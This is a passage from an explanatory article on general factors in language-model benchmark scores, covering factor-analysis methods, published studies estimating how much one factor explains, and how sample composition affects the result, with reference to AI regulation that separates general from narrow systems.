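# General factors in AI benchmark scores and the classification of individual systems as general or narrow

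## What is a general factor, and how is it found in benchmark scores?

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that is related to every test in a set and accounts for much of the difference in scores between the people or systems taking those tests. The best-known example in psychology is *g*, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on the others. In the 2020s, researchers began looking for a general factor in large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Models that score high on one benchmark mostly score high on the others too, and one number per model can summarise much of that pattern.

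The finding may be useful in policy, because some proposals for regulating AI would restrict broad systems but not narrow ones, which requires a way to tell them apart. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill of this kind in the US Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines a banned system partly by human-level performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of hopes for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a separate category for general-purpose models, which it defines by "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks. Neither quoted phrase specifies how to measure breadth.

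*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in its sample do not define general-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) acknowledges that there is no clear consensus on the two terms in its title. Regulators can avoid the need for a definition by regulating the amount of computation used in training. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets its strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations. An inspector can count operations, but the count measures the size of a training run, not the range of tasks that the resulting model can do.

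A general factor may be the missing measure, since anyone with a table of benchmark scores can compute one and give each model a position on it. Whether it can serve as that measure depends on what a model's position means, which is easiest to see by following the calculation.

### Spearman's g

The method began in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared children's school performance with their sensory abilities. For pupils at one preparatory school, he had their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and a ranking of their musical talent. The correlations within this set of tests, or battery, were all positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. They ranged from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music.

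Spearman also noticed that the correlations in the table followed an order. Classics had the highest correlations with the other tests, French came next, and the order was nearly the same in every column. A single common factor would produce this pattern. A test's loading is the strength of its relation to the factor. If the tests share only that factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Fitting one factor to Spearman's table gives loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French and 0.80 for English. The predicted correlations are close to the observed ones but not exact. For classics and French the prediction is 0.84 and the observed value is 0.83, while for French and English they are 0.71 and 0.67.

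Later work confirmed the positive manifold on a much larger scale. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations in every one, along with a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance and sometimes more. In human test batteries, the general component usually accounts for 40 to 50%. Narrower abilities, the peculiarities of single tests and measurement error account for the rest. *g* depends little on the choice of battery if the tests are diverse. When a large sample of people takes two different batteries, the two general factors correlate highly.

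### From a table of scores to a factor

For language models, the procedure starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled such a table for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from technical reports and third-party evaluations. Only 42% of its cells had a score, because old models had never been tested on the new benchmarks and new models had mostly not been tested on the old ones. With gaps like these, including more benchmarks in an analysis means including fewer models. Krakauer's main analysis used five benchmarks and the 19 models with a score on all five.

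Next the analyst standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark with scores between 20 and 90 would count for far more than one with scores between 80 and 90. After standardising, a score of zero is the average for the models in the table, and a score of +1 is one standard deviation above that average, so every later number is relative to those models.

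The analyst then computes the correlation between every pair of columns and puts the results in a square table called the correlation matrix. If all the correlations are positive, the battery shows a positive manifold. The next steps use only the correlation matrix.

The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and its weights form the first eigenvector. The second component is the most variable such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. Dividing the first eigenvalue by that number gives the first component's share of the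 total variance.

Every correlation matrix has a first eigenvalue, so the arithmetic always produces a first component. If all the correlations are positive, every test is also guaranteed a positive relation to that component. But the method doesn't make the correlations positive or large. Their sign and size are observations about the test takers. Because a first component is guaranteed, some critics have suspected that a general factor is an artefact of the arithmetic. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that *g* was a necessary outcome of the method, a claim that Deary and colleagues reject.

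A benchmark's loading on a component is its correlation with that component, which equals the benchmark's weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. The raw weights are sometimes called loadings too, which can make the correlations seem weaker than they are. For example, the loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 that Krakauer gives for the five benchmarks are raw eigenvector weights. The first eigenvalue is 4.50, so the corresponding correlations are between about 0.93 and 0.98.

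Analysts must also decide how many components or factors to keep. An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1. The reasoning is that a component should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. The rule keeps too many components in small samples, where chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1. For example, with four models and four benchmarks, at most three eigenvalues can differ from zero, and since they must add up to 4, they average at least 1.33. Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in a group of four recent models and rightly judged that this could not establish a second factor.

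Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off with the eigenvalues expected by chance. In its permutation form, the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which keeps each benchmark's scores but removes any relation between benchmarks. The analyst then computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times, to find how large the first, second and third eigenvalues become by chance in a table of that size. The analyst keeps a component only if its observed eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding chance value, usually the average or the 95th percentile of the shuffled results.

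### Principal components and factors

Researchers often use principal component analysis and factor analysis interchangeably. When there is a strong general factor, the two methods rank models in nearly the same order, but they serve different purposes and give different percentages of variance explained.

Suppose that many models are tested on three benchmarks, one each in mathematics, programming and reading, and that the scores on every pair of benchmarks correlate at 0.7. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first principal component accounts for 2.4 of the total variance of 3, or 80%, and each benchmark correlates with it at √0.8, about 0.89.

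A one-factor model uses only the correlations. To reproduce them, the three loadings must be equal and have pairwise products of 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The square of the loading is the share of each benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 70%. The other 30% comes from skills that only that benchmark tests and from noise.

| | First principal component | One-factor model |
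|---|---|---|
| Variance it summarises | All of it, including what is specific to each benchmark | Only what the benchmarks share |
| Loading of each benchmark | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Share of total variance | 80% | 70% |
| Correlation it implies between two benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.70 (the observed value) |

The extra ten points come from variance that the benchmarks do not share. A principal component is a sum of the scores, so it includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. With *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of the variance, while the factor accounts for *r*. For ten benchmarks correlated at 0.7, the figures are 73% and 70%. The gap shrinks as *k* grows, so it matters most in short batteries, which are common in work on language models. Even with three uncorrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for a third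 of the variance.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) chose factor analysis for this reason when they studied 60 models on 44 tasks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They write the correlation matrix as **R** = **ΛΛ**ᵀ + **Ψ**. **Λ** holds the loadings, which generate all the correlations between tasks. **Ψ** is diagonal and holds the uniquenesses, the part of each task's variance that no common factor explains. The explained part is the task's communality. In the three-benchmark example, each communality is 0.7 and each uniqueness is 0.3.

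A model's position on a factor has to be estimated because a factor, unlike a principal component, is not a sum of observed scores. The common regression method, which Maimon and colleagues use, weights each standardised score according to the loadings and the correlations between benchmarks. In the example, every benchmark gets a weight of about 0.35. A model one standard deviation above average on all three benchmarks has a factor score of 1.05. A model three standard deviations above average in mathematics and average in programming and reading has the same factor score, because with equal weights the estimate depends only on the sum of the three scores.

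### Group factors and the general factor

Real batteries rarely have such even correlations. Two mathematics benchmarks usually correlate more with each other than either does with a reading benchmark, even among models with the same overall standing. A group factor is a dimension that only some of the benchmarks share, such as mathematics, once the general factor is out of the way. There are several ways to combine the two kinds of factor in one model. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures on answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance and tests how well they reproduce the data. (Exploratory analysis, the kind in the previous sections, lets the data determine the factors.)

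In a second-order model, each benchmark score depends on a group factor, and each group factor depends on the general factor. A benchmark's score is λ*f* + noise, where the group factor *f* equals γ*g* + a remainder, and *g* is the general factor. For example, general ability makes a model better at mathematics, which raises its score on a mathematics benchmark.

The bifactor model lets the general factor and the group factors both act directly on scores. A score is λ₁*g* + λ₂*f* + noise, where the group factor *f* is independent of *g* and of the other group factors. A mathematics score, for example, reflects general standing, plus whatever is special to mathematics, plus noise. The second-order model is a restricted case in which the ratio of general to group influence must be the same for every benchmark in a group. Because the bifactor model is more flexible, it can fit accidental patterns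 more easily. Hardy and colleagues addressed this risk by testing each structure on held-out answers and on benchmarks with randomly reassigned items.

When benchmarks also load on group factors, the first principal component can account for more of the variance than the general factor does. Suppose a battery has three mathematics benchmarks and three language benchmarks, each with a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.5 on its own group factor. Benchmarks in the same group then correlate at 0.74 (0.49 from the general factor and 0.25 from the group factor), and benchmarks in different groups correlate at 0.49. The general factor explains 49% of the variance of each benchmark. The first principal component accounts for 66% of the total variance because it also includes some of the group and benchmark-specific variance.

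Omega hierarchical gives yet another figure. It is the share of variance in the total score that is due to the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in models' overall averages that reflects the general factor. For the six benchmarks it is 17.64/23.7, or 74%. The group factors account for another 19% and the benchmark-specific parts for 7%. Omega hierarchical is higher than the 49% for single benchmarks because the general part adds up across all six, while the specific parts largely cancel out. So claims that one factor "explains" half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the variation could all describe the same data.

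In this example, the second component separates mathematics from language and has an eigenvalue of 1.01, so the Kaiser criterion would keep it. Parallel analysis would discard it in a sample of a few dozen models, because shuffled data of that size regularly give a second eigenvalue well above 1.01. The analyst would then report a single factor even though the battery contains two real groups. A strong general factor leaves little variance for other factors, so finding only one factor in a small sample may mean that the others were too weak to detect.

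An analysis can also miss a general factor that exists. When it keeps several factors, the loadings have no unique solution, because rotating the axes changes the loadings but not how well the factors fit the correlations. Varimax, a popular rotation, rotates the axes toward factors that each have a few high loadings and many low ones. This makes the factors easier to name, but it tends to spread the general factor across the group factors until no single factor looks general. Maimon and colleagues, who kept eight factors, describe that number as a balance between statistical support and interpretability and don't claim it is the only correct one.

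### Single questions

Everything so far treats a benchmark as one score. Item response theory works with the single questions, or items, and predicts whether a given test taker will answer each one correctly. In the basic two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. The chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply it rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for an item with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for an item with a discrimination of 2.

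The formula is closely related to the factor model. Hardy and colleagues treat each answer as the result of a hidden continuous quantity, which is a loading times an ability, plus noise. The answer is correct when this quantity passes a threshold. Discrimination corresponds to the loading, and difficulty to the threshold. If each model has a single θ, that ability is a general factor at the level of items. Adding group abilities turns the formula into an item-level bifactor model.

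### The regularity and its cause

These calculations don't show what causes the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly across tests. Psychometric *g* is among the most replicated findings in psychology, but psychological *g* is still a hypothesis. Deary and colleagues list the meaning of *g* as unknown, even after more than a century of research.

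*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes reflective models, in which the factor stands for a real attribute that causes test performance, from formative models, in which the factor is a result of that performance. A price index is formative because price increases raise it, not the other way around. The equations of factor analysis are reflective in form, since they treat the scores as generated by the factor, but a good fit does not show that a real attribute causes the scores.

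A general factor can reflect one ability or many overlapping skills. In the example of three benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, one ability with a loading of 0.84 on each would produce those correlations. A hundred small, unrelated skills of equal weight would also produce them if each benchmark drew on 70 of the skills and any two benchmarks had 49 in common, because 49/70 is 0.7. The eigenvalues, the loadings and the 70% of variance explained by the factor would be identical in both cases. Spearman allowed for both possibilities in 1904, when he attributed the correlations he studied to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its psychological nature as a later and very different task.

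## How much of the variation in language model scores does one factor explain?

Published estimates of how much of the variance in language model scores one factor explains range from about two-thirds to nine-tenths, and some researchers have preferred three or eight factors to one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method, and two of the best-known estimates are nearly equal when calculated the same way.

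### The first studies

Factor analysis needs many test takers, and until the early 2020s there were too few capable language models to use it on them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. The models included several versions of GPT-3 and systems from Anthropic and Cohere. The tasks ranged from school mathematics and news summaries to predicting the next piece of a text. The researchers left out some of HELM's 34 tasks because they had too many missing scores, lacked a clear cognitive basis or nearly duplicated another task.

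Most of the correlations between tasks were positive, and the average was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs, and arrived at three factors. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% together. Based on the tasks with the highest loadings, they named the factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and they concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

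With only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually look for at least 0.95. The CFI measures how much better a factor model reproduces the correlations than a model that assumes no correlations. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, which sorted the tasks into much the same three groups.

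In 2023, David Ilić reported that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in language model scores. The revised version, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), reported 66%. The revision used new data, different tests and a different factor model, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one change.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were slight variations on one another, and counting them separately would have exaggerated the sample size. The researchers removed models with almost identical scores, then models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which left 591. Two larger samples, selected with looser rules for duplicates, gave very similar results.

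The correlations between the battery's 12 tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in the test scores and 94% of the variance in models' total scores (omega hierarchical = 0.94). Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence", partly because the battery had no spatial tests. They left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only acquired expertise.

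### How the 66% came about

Ilić and Gignac found the factor model behind the 66% by exploring their data after the model they had planned to test failed on the same data. They had expected four group factors (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain knowledge) with a general factor above them, but the estimated leftover variances of two group factors were negative, which is impossible for a real variance. A structure chosen by exploration tends to fit better in the sample that suggested it than in a new one. The two larger samples are a weak check on this because they contain most of the same models.

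Parallel analysis supported a single factor, but a model with only one factor also fitted poorly. Its Tucker–Lewis index, a fit measure similar to the CFI with the same usual threshold of 0.95, was 0.81. Adding a second factor raised the index to 0.87 but gave one test an implausible loading of 1.07. So one factor was dominant but not enough to describe these data, and the 34% of the variation outside the 66% it explained was not necessarily noise.

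Ilić and Gignac accepted a bifactor model with one group factor, shared by the knowledge and reading tests. They also let the residuals, the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain, correlate within three pairs of tests. Two of the pairs had very high correlations, 0.97 for European and US history and 0.95 for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense in language. The third was a pair of mathematics tests, whose residuals they allowed to correlate after a diagnostic showed that this would improve the fit. With these additions the CFI rose to 0.98.

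Correlated residuals affect both the model's fit and the size of the general factor. They keep the excess correlation between the history tests out of the general factor, which would otherwise have to help account for the full 0.97 and could raise those tests' loadings. This probably makes the 66% more accurate, but it also means that the final model's fit is not evidence for one factor alone. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, warns that such correlations reflect common variance beyond the factors and need to be explained by the tests' content. This is easy for the history tests, since both require close reading of historical passages.

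Before the analysis, Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions from some tests if the questions had no positive item-total correlation, meaning that models that did well on the rest of the test were no more likely to answer them correctly. This is normal practice in test construction, because such questions are often faulty. It also makes each test more consistent, which can raise the correlations between tests. The omissions cannot create a positive manifold between unrelated tests, but they probably raised the correlations somewhat.

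The choice of tests matters more. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The correlations between the three knowledge tests were 0.98 or 0.99, so they were in effect one test counted three times. Keeping only one knowledge test and one history test would lower the mean correlation in the battery from 0.73 to 0.67.

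The omega hierarchical of 0.94 also deserves some caution, because a rough check gives a lower figure. For 12 standardised tests with an average general loading of 0.81, the general factor contributes a variance of (12 × 0.81)², or about 94, to the total score. With a mean correlation of 0.73, the total score has a variance of 12 + 132 × 0.73, or about 108. The general factor's share is therefore about 0.87. This is still high, but it is within the range that Ilić and Gignac give for human batteries, the middle to high 0.80s, while 0.94 is above it.

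The mean correlation between language model tests, 0.73, is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests, partly because human tests contain more measurement error, which lowers correlations. The language model tests had a median reliability of 0.97 (a reliability of 1 means no random error), partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by the reliability estimates what it would be without error. That gives about 0.56 to 0.67 for people and 0.75 for language models. This difference is much smaller, and the narrow range of tests given to the models could account for some of it.

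### One factor and three factors in the same data

Burnell and colleagues' three factors may seem to contradict a general factor, but the three were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, and reasoning correlated at 0.22 with language modelling. A second-order model, in which the group factors themselves depend on a general factor, can account for these correlations exactly. If the loadings of comprehension, reasoning and language modelling on the general factor are *c*, *r* and *l*, then

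*c* × *r* = 0.51, *c* × *l* = 0.43, *r* × *l* = 0.22

The solution is *c* ≈ 1.00, *r* ≈ 0.51 and *l* ≈ 0.43. Each task's loading on the general factor is the sum of its loadings on the three factors, each multiplied by that factor's value. All 27 tasks have positive general loadings, ranging from 0.22 for questions from a law school admission test to 0.95 for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

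The general factor obtained this way explains about 48% of the variance in the task scores and about 77% of the variance in models' overall totals. The mean correlation between the 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first principal component of the same scores must explain at least 58% of their variance. All three figures are compatible with the 82% that Burnell and colleagues report for their three factors together. One factor and three correlated factors are two ways of describing the same correlations here, and the choice between them depends on whether the three factors' overlap or their differences matter more for the purpose at hand.

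These numbers are rough. The estimated correlation between reasoning and language modelling is 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. If the true value were 0.30, comprehension would have a loading of 0.86 on the general factor instead of 1.00. A sample of 29 models is too small to tell whether the general factor is almost the same thing as comprehension.

The differences among the three factors also matter. Of the 29 models, those that had received instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests and answering questions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A single overall score would mostly hide this, because the two effects partly cancel out. However, most of the language modelling tasks were unusual because they measured how well a model predicts ordinary text rather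 than whether it gives correct answers, and training a model to answer questions could well make it worse at that kind of prediction.

### More recent studies

The models in the early studies are now several generations old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor.

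Many current benchmarks seem to measure the same thing, which Haznitrama and colleagues see as a limitation. They built three new tests from ones that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, in which the test taker completes an abstract pattern; a search task that requires keeping track of earlier moves; and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without notice. They gave these to ten recent models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to tasks quite unlike the usual ones. However, the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about a single test, but the result suggests that a battery with more visual puzzles would have a weaker general factor.

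Maimon and colleagues found eight factors across 44 tasks, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, instruction following, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format did not always fall under the same factor. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering benchmarks, but GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, fell under reasoning, while TriviaQA, which requires finding evidence in documents, fell under long-document comprehension.

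The count of eight factors depends heavily on the rules used to choose it. Maimon and colleagues used the Kaiser criterion, which tends to keep too many factors, and required the factors together to explain at least 85% of the variance. They set that 85% as a target, whereas Ilić found that a single factor explained 85%. Maimon and colleagues also kept their factors uncorrelated, which spreads any general factor across all eight. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, so a general factor can be recovered from their results. The eight-factor study therefore shows that language models differ in more than one way, but it is not evidence against a general factor.

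### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The difference between Ilić and Gignac's 66% and Haznitrama and colleagues' 75% comes almost entirely from method, not from a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac used a bifactor model, in which a group factor and three correlated residuals also account for some of the shared variance. Haznitrama and colleagues used a model with a single factor, which has to account for all of it. A single factor fitted to Ilić and Gignac's published correlations explains about 74%.

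The studies are easier to compare on a single statistic, the first principal component's share of the total variance. The last column of the table gives this share for three of them, estimated from their published correlations or loadings.

| Study | Models and tests | Published result | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three correlated factors, 82% together | At least 58% |
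| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | General factor in a bifactor model, 66% | About 76% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Single factor, 75% | About 78% |

Even these figures are not strictly comparable, because the batteries differ. The lowest figure comes from Burnell and colleagues, whose battery was the most varied and included summaries, toxicity detection and text prediction alongside the usual questions. The first component also tends to explain more of the variation when a battery has few tests. In Krakauer's five benchmarks, for example, it explains 90%.

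The percentage also depends on the denominator. Some researchers divide the variance due to the general factor by the total variance, and others divide it by the common variance, which excludes variance specific to one test. For Burnell and colleagues' tasks, the general factor explains 48% of the total variance and all three factors together explain 82%, so the general factor explains 59% of the common variance. Both 48% and 59% are correct, but a reader who sees only one percentage can't tell which denominator was used.

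Missing scores also affect the result. Haznitrama and colleagues included only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, and Burnell and colleagues dropped tasks that lacked scores for many models. Such rules favour benchmarks that testers run on almost every model and are likely to exclude benchmarks for specialised skills, which testers run only on models built for those skills. Specialised benchmarks are the most likely to correlate weakly with the rest, so leaving them out probably makes the general factor look stronger.

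Correlations also depend on the scale of the scores. Most benchmark scores lie between 0 and 100%, and gains near the top are often harder than gains in the middle. Federiakin therefore converts each score to a logit, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, before the factor analysis. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is almost twice as large as one from 50% to 60%. Federiakin applied the method to both versions (3,792 and 1,543 models) of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Each version averages scores on six benchmarks, and Federiakin aimed to replace this average with a factor score, which gives more weight to the benchmarks that measure the common ability best.

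Federiakin used benchmark averages because there were too few language models for a factor analysis of individual questions. Such an analysis has to estimate at least one number for each question, and the leaderboard's benchmarks contain many thousands of questions.

### Six structures compared

*AI Cartography*, by Hardy and colleagues, avoids this problem and is the most thorough test so far of whether a general factor describes language models well. The researchers used about 88 million answers from 4,287 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult reasoning puzzles (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval). The researchers drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted six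 competing structures to the answers, and repeated this 400 times with new questions, so a conclusion that holds across the draws can't depend on a few peculiar questions.

In one structure, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, which is roughly what people assume when they read benchmark scores one by one. Another has only a general factor. The correlated-factors structure has one ability per benchmark and lets these abilities correlate freely. The second-order and bifactor structures add a general factor in the two ways explained earlier, with each benchmark as a group. The correlated bifactor structure also lets the benchmark factors correlate.

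Hardy and colleagues judged the structures by how well they reproduced the correlations between questions and how well they predicted answers held back from the analysis. They measured the predictions by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They also refitted the structures after shuffling the questions among the benchmarks, so that a "mathematics" factor, for example, covered a random mixture of questions.

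| Structure | CFI | CFI after shuffling | AUC on held-back answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The independent structure predicted answers as well as any other, because each benchmark's factor already includes whatever general ability the benchmark measures. But it could not account for the correlations between benchmarks, so its CFI was very low. The correlated bifactor structure reproduced the correlations best but predicted new answers poorly, which is a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor structure because it did well on both measures. It also fitted significantly better than each of the four simpler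 structures in every draw where they made the comparison.

The bifactor model's better fit is only partly evidence of real differences between the benchmarks. Adding benchmark factors to the general factor raised the CFI from 0.76 to 0.84, but adding factors for randomly shuffled groups of questions instead raised it to 0.80. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the flexibility of the bifactor structure. The evidence for the general factor is stronger, because it accounts for most of the fit however the questions are grouped.

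The benchmark-specific factors were also hard to measure reliably. In the bifactor structure, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85 on held-out data, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor, 0.62 for the MATH factor, and less than 0.30 for the other four. Each draw included only a small number of questions, and longer tests would be more reliable. Still, after accounting for the general factor, most of these benchmarks provide little reliable information about how models differ.

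### What no structure explained

None of the six structures reached the usual CFI threshold of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues reply that statisticians set such thresholds for much smaller data sets, and that with thousands of models even trivial errors can count against a structure. But they also found that under every structure, some pairs of questions remained related beyond the factors they shared, which should not happen if the structure is right. They tested this by estimating, for each pair, how much the fit would improve if the two residuals could correlate.

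One likely cause is a shared feature of the tests that is unrelated to the intended ability. For example, if some models often give the right answer in the wrong format, they will lose points on every benchmark that requires a specific format, and scores on those benchmarks' questions will correlate for that reason alone. If nearly all the benchmarks require the same format, the effect may even look like general ability. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models of human test scores tend to overstate the general factor by absorbing such effects into it, and that nobody has yet studied whether this also happens with language models.

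The largest errors in the other direction involved MuSR, which tests story reasoning, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. The structures implied a stronger relation between the two than the answers showed. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions better may make them slightly worse at the looser reasoning in MuSR. Their observational data can't confirm this.

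### From leaderboard rank to factor rank

For most models on the leaderboard, it matters little whether the ranking uses the general factor or the plain average. Hardy and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the published ranking and a ranking by the general factor. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, was 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models kept the same order.

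The top of the ranking changed far more. Only one of the about 43 models in the top 1% was still there after the change, although about 90% remained in the top tenth. Of the models in the lowest 1%, 64% stayed in that group. Scores at the top are close together, so a small change in method can move a model past many others.

The factor scores, however, came from a statistical model that also took account of each language model's size, its type of training and who had submitted it. When a model's answers leave its ability uncertain, this method moves the estimate toward what is typical for similar models. Some of the reshuffling may therefore come from this background information rather than from the general factor. The reshuffling is good evidence that a model's exact place among the leaders is fragile, but it does not show that the factor ranking is more accurate.

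## How far does the factor depend on which models are in the sample?

A general factor describes how the models in a sample differ, so adding or removing models can strengthen it, weaken it or make it disappear, even though no model's answers have changed. Psychologists can try to sample a population of people that exists whether or not anyone tests it, but it is less clear what a representative sample of language models would be. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the available models change much faster than human abilities do.

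### Range of ability

Suppose general ability accounts for 70% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, and the other 30% is specific to each benchmark. The two benchmarks then correlate at 0.7. Now suppose the benchmarks and their relation to ability stay the same, but the standard deviation of general ability in the sample is half as large. The variance due to general ability falls from 0.7 to 0.175, while the specific variance stays at 0.3, so the correlation drops to 0.175/0.475, or 0.37. If the standard deviation is instead twice the original, the correlation rises to 0.90.

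Samples that mix tiny and huge models, or old and new ones, have a wide range of ability and tend to produce a strong factor. Benchmarks that have become too easy weaken it, because scores close to the maximum hardly vary. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were this easy, older ones more often than newer ones.

A narrow range of ability may also explain why HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro in Krakauer's data. MMLU-Pro dates from 2024 and few early models have a score on it, so the comparison leaves out most of the weak models, and the rest differ less in ability. Krakauer suggests instead that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent.

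### A shared time trend

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates each model's overall capability from many benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between this estimate and release date across 757 models. A trend this strong can produce a general factor even among otherwise unrelated skills.

Take two unrelated skills, and suppose that half of the variance of each comes from a shared time trend and half from independent variation:

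score = √0.5 × trend + √0.5 × independent part

The two scores share only the trend, so they correlate at √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first component accounts for 1.5 of the total variance of 2, or 75%. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero and the first component would account for 50%, the lowest possible share with two tests.

Parallel analysis does not protect against this. With five such skills, the first eigenvalue is 3. Krakauer found that in a table of 19 models and five benchmarks, chance produces a first eigenvalue above 2.06 only 5% of the time. The analyst would therefore rightly keep the component, because the correlations are real. But the correlations would arise only because all five skills improved over the same years.

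### Krakauer's "rise and fall"

In an April 2026 study, Krakauer tries to separate the trend from the rest of the factor. The study's 39 models range from GPT-2 (2019) to late-2025 releases such as Gemini 3 Pro. Eight of its 14 benchmarks had enough overlapping scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with a mean of 0.82. Among 19 models, the first component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond (a selection of GPQA's science questions), MATH and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

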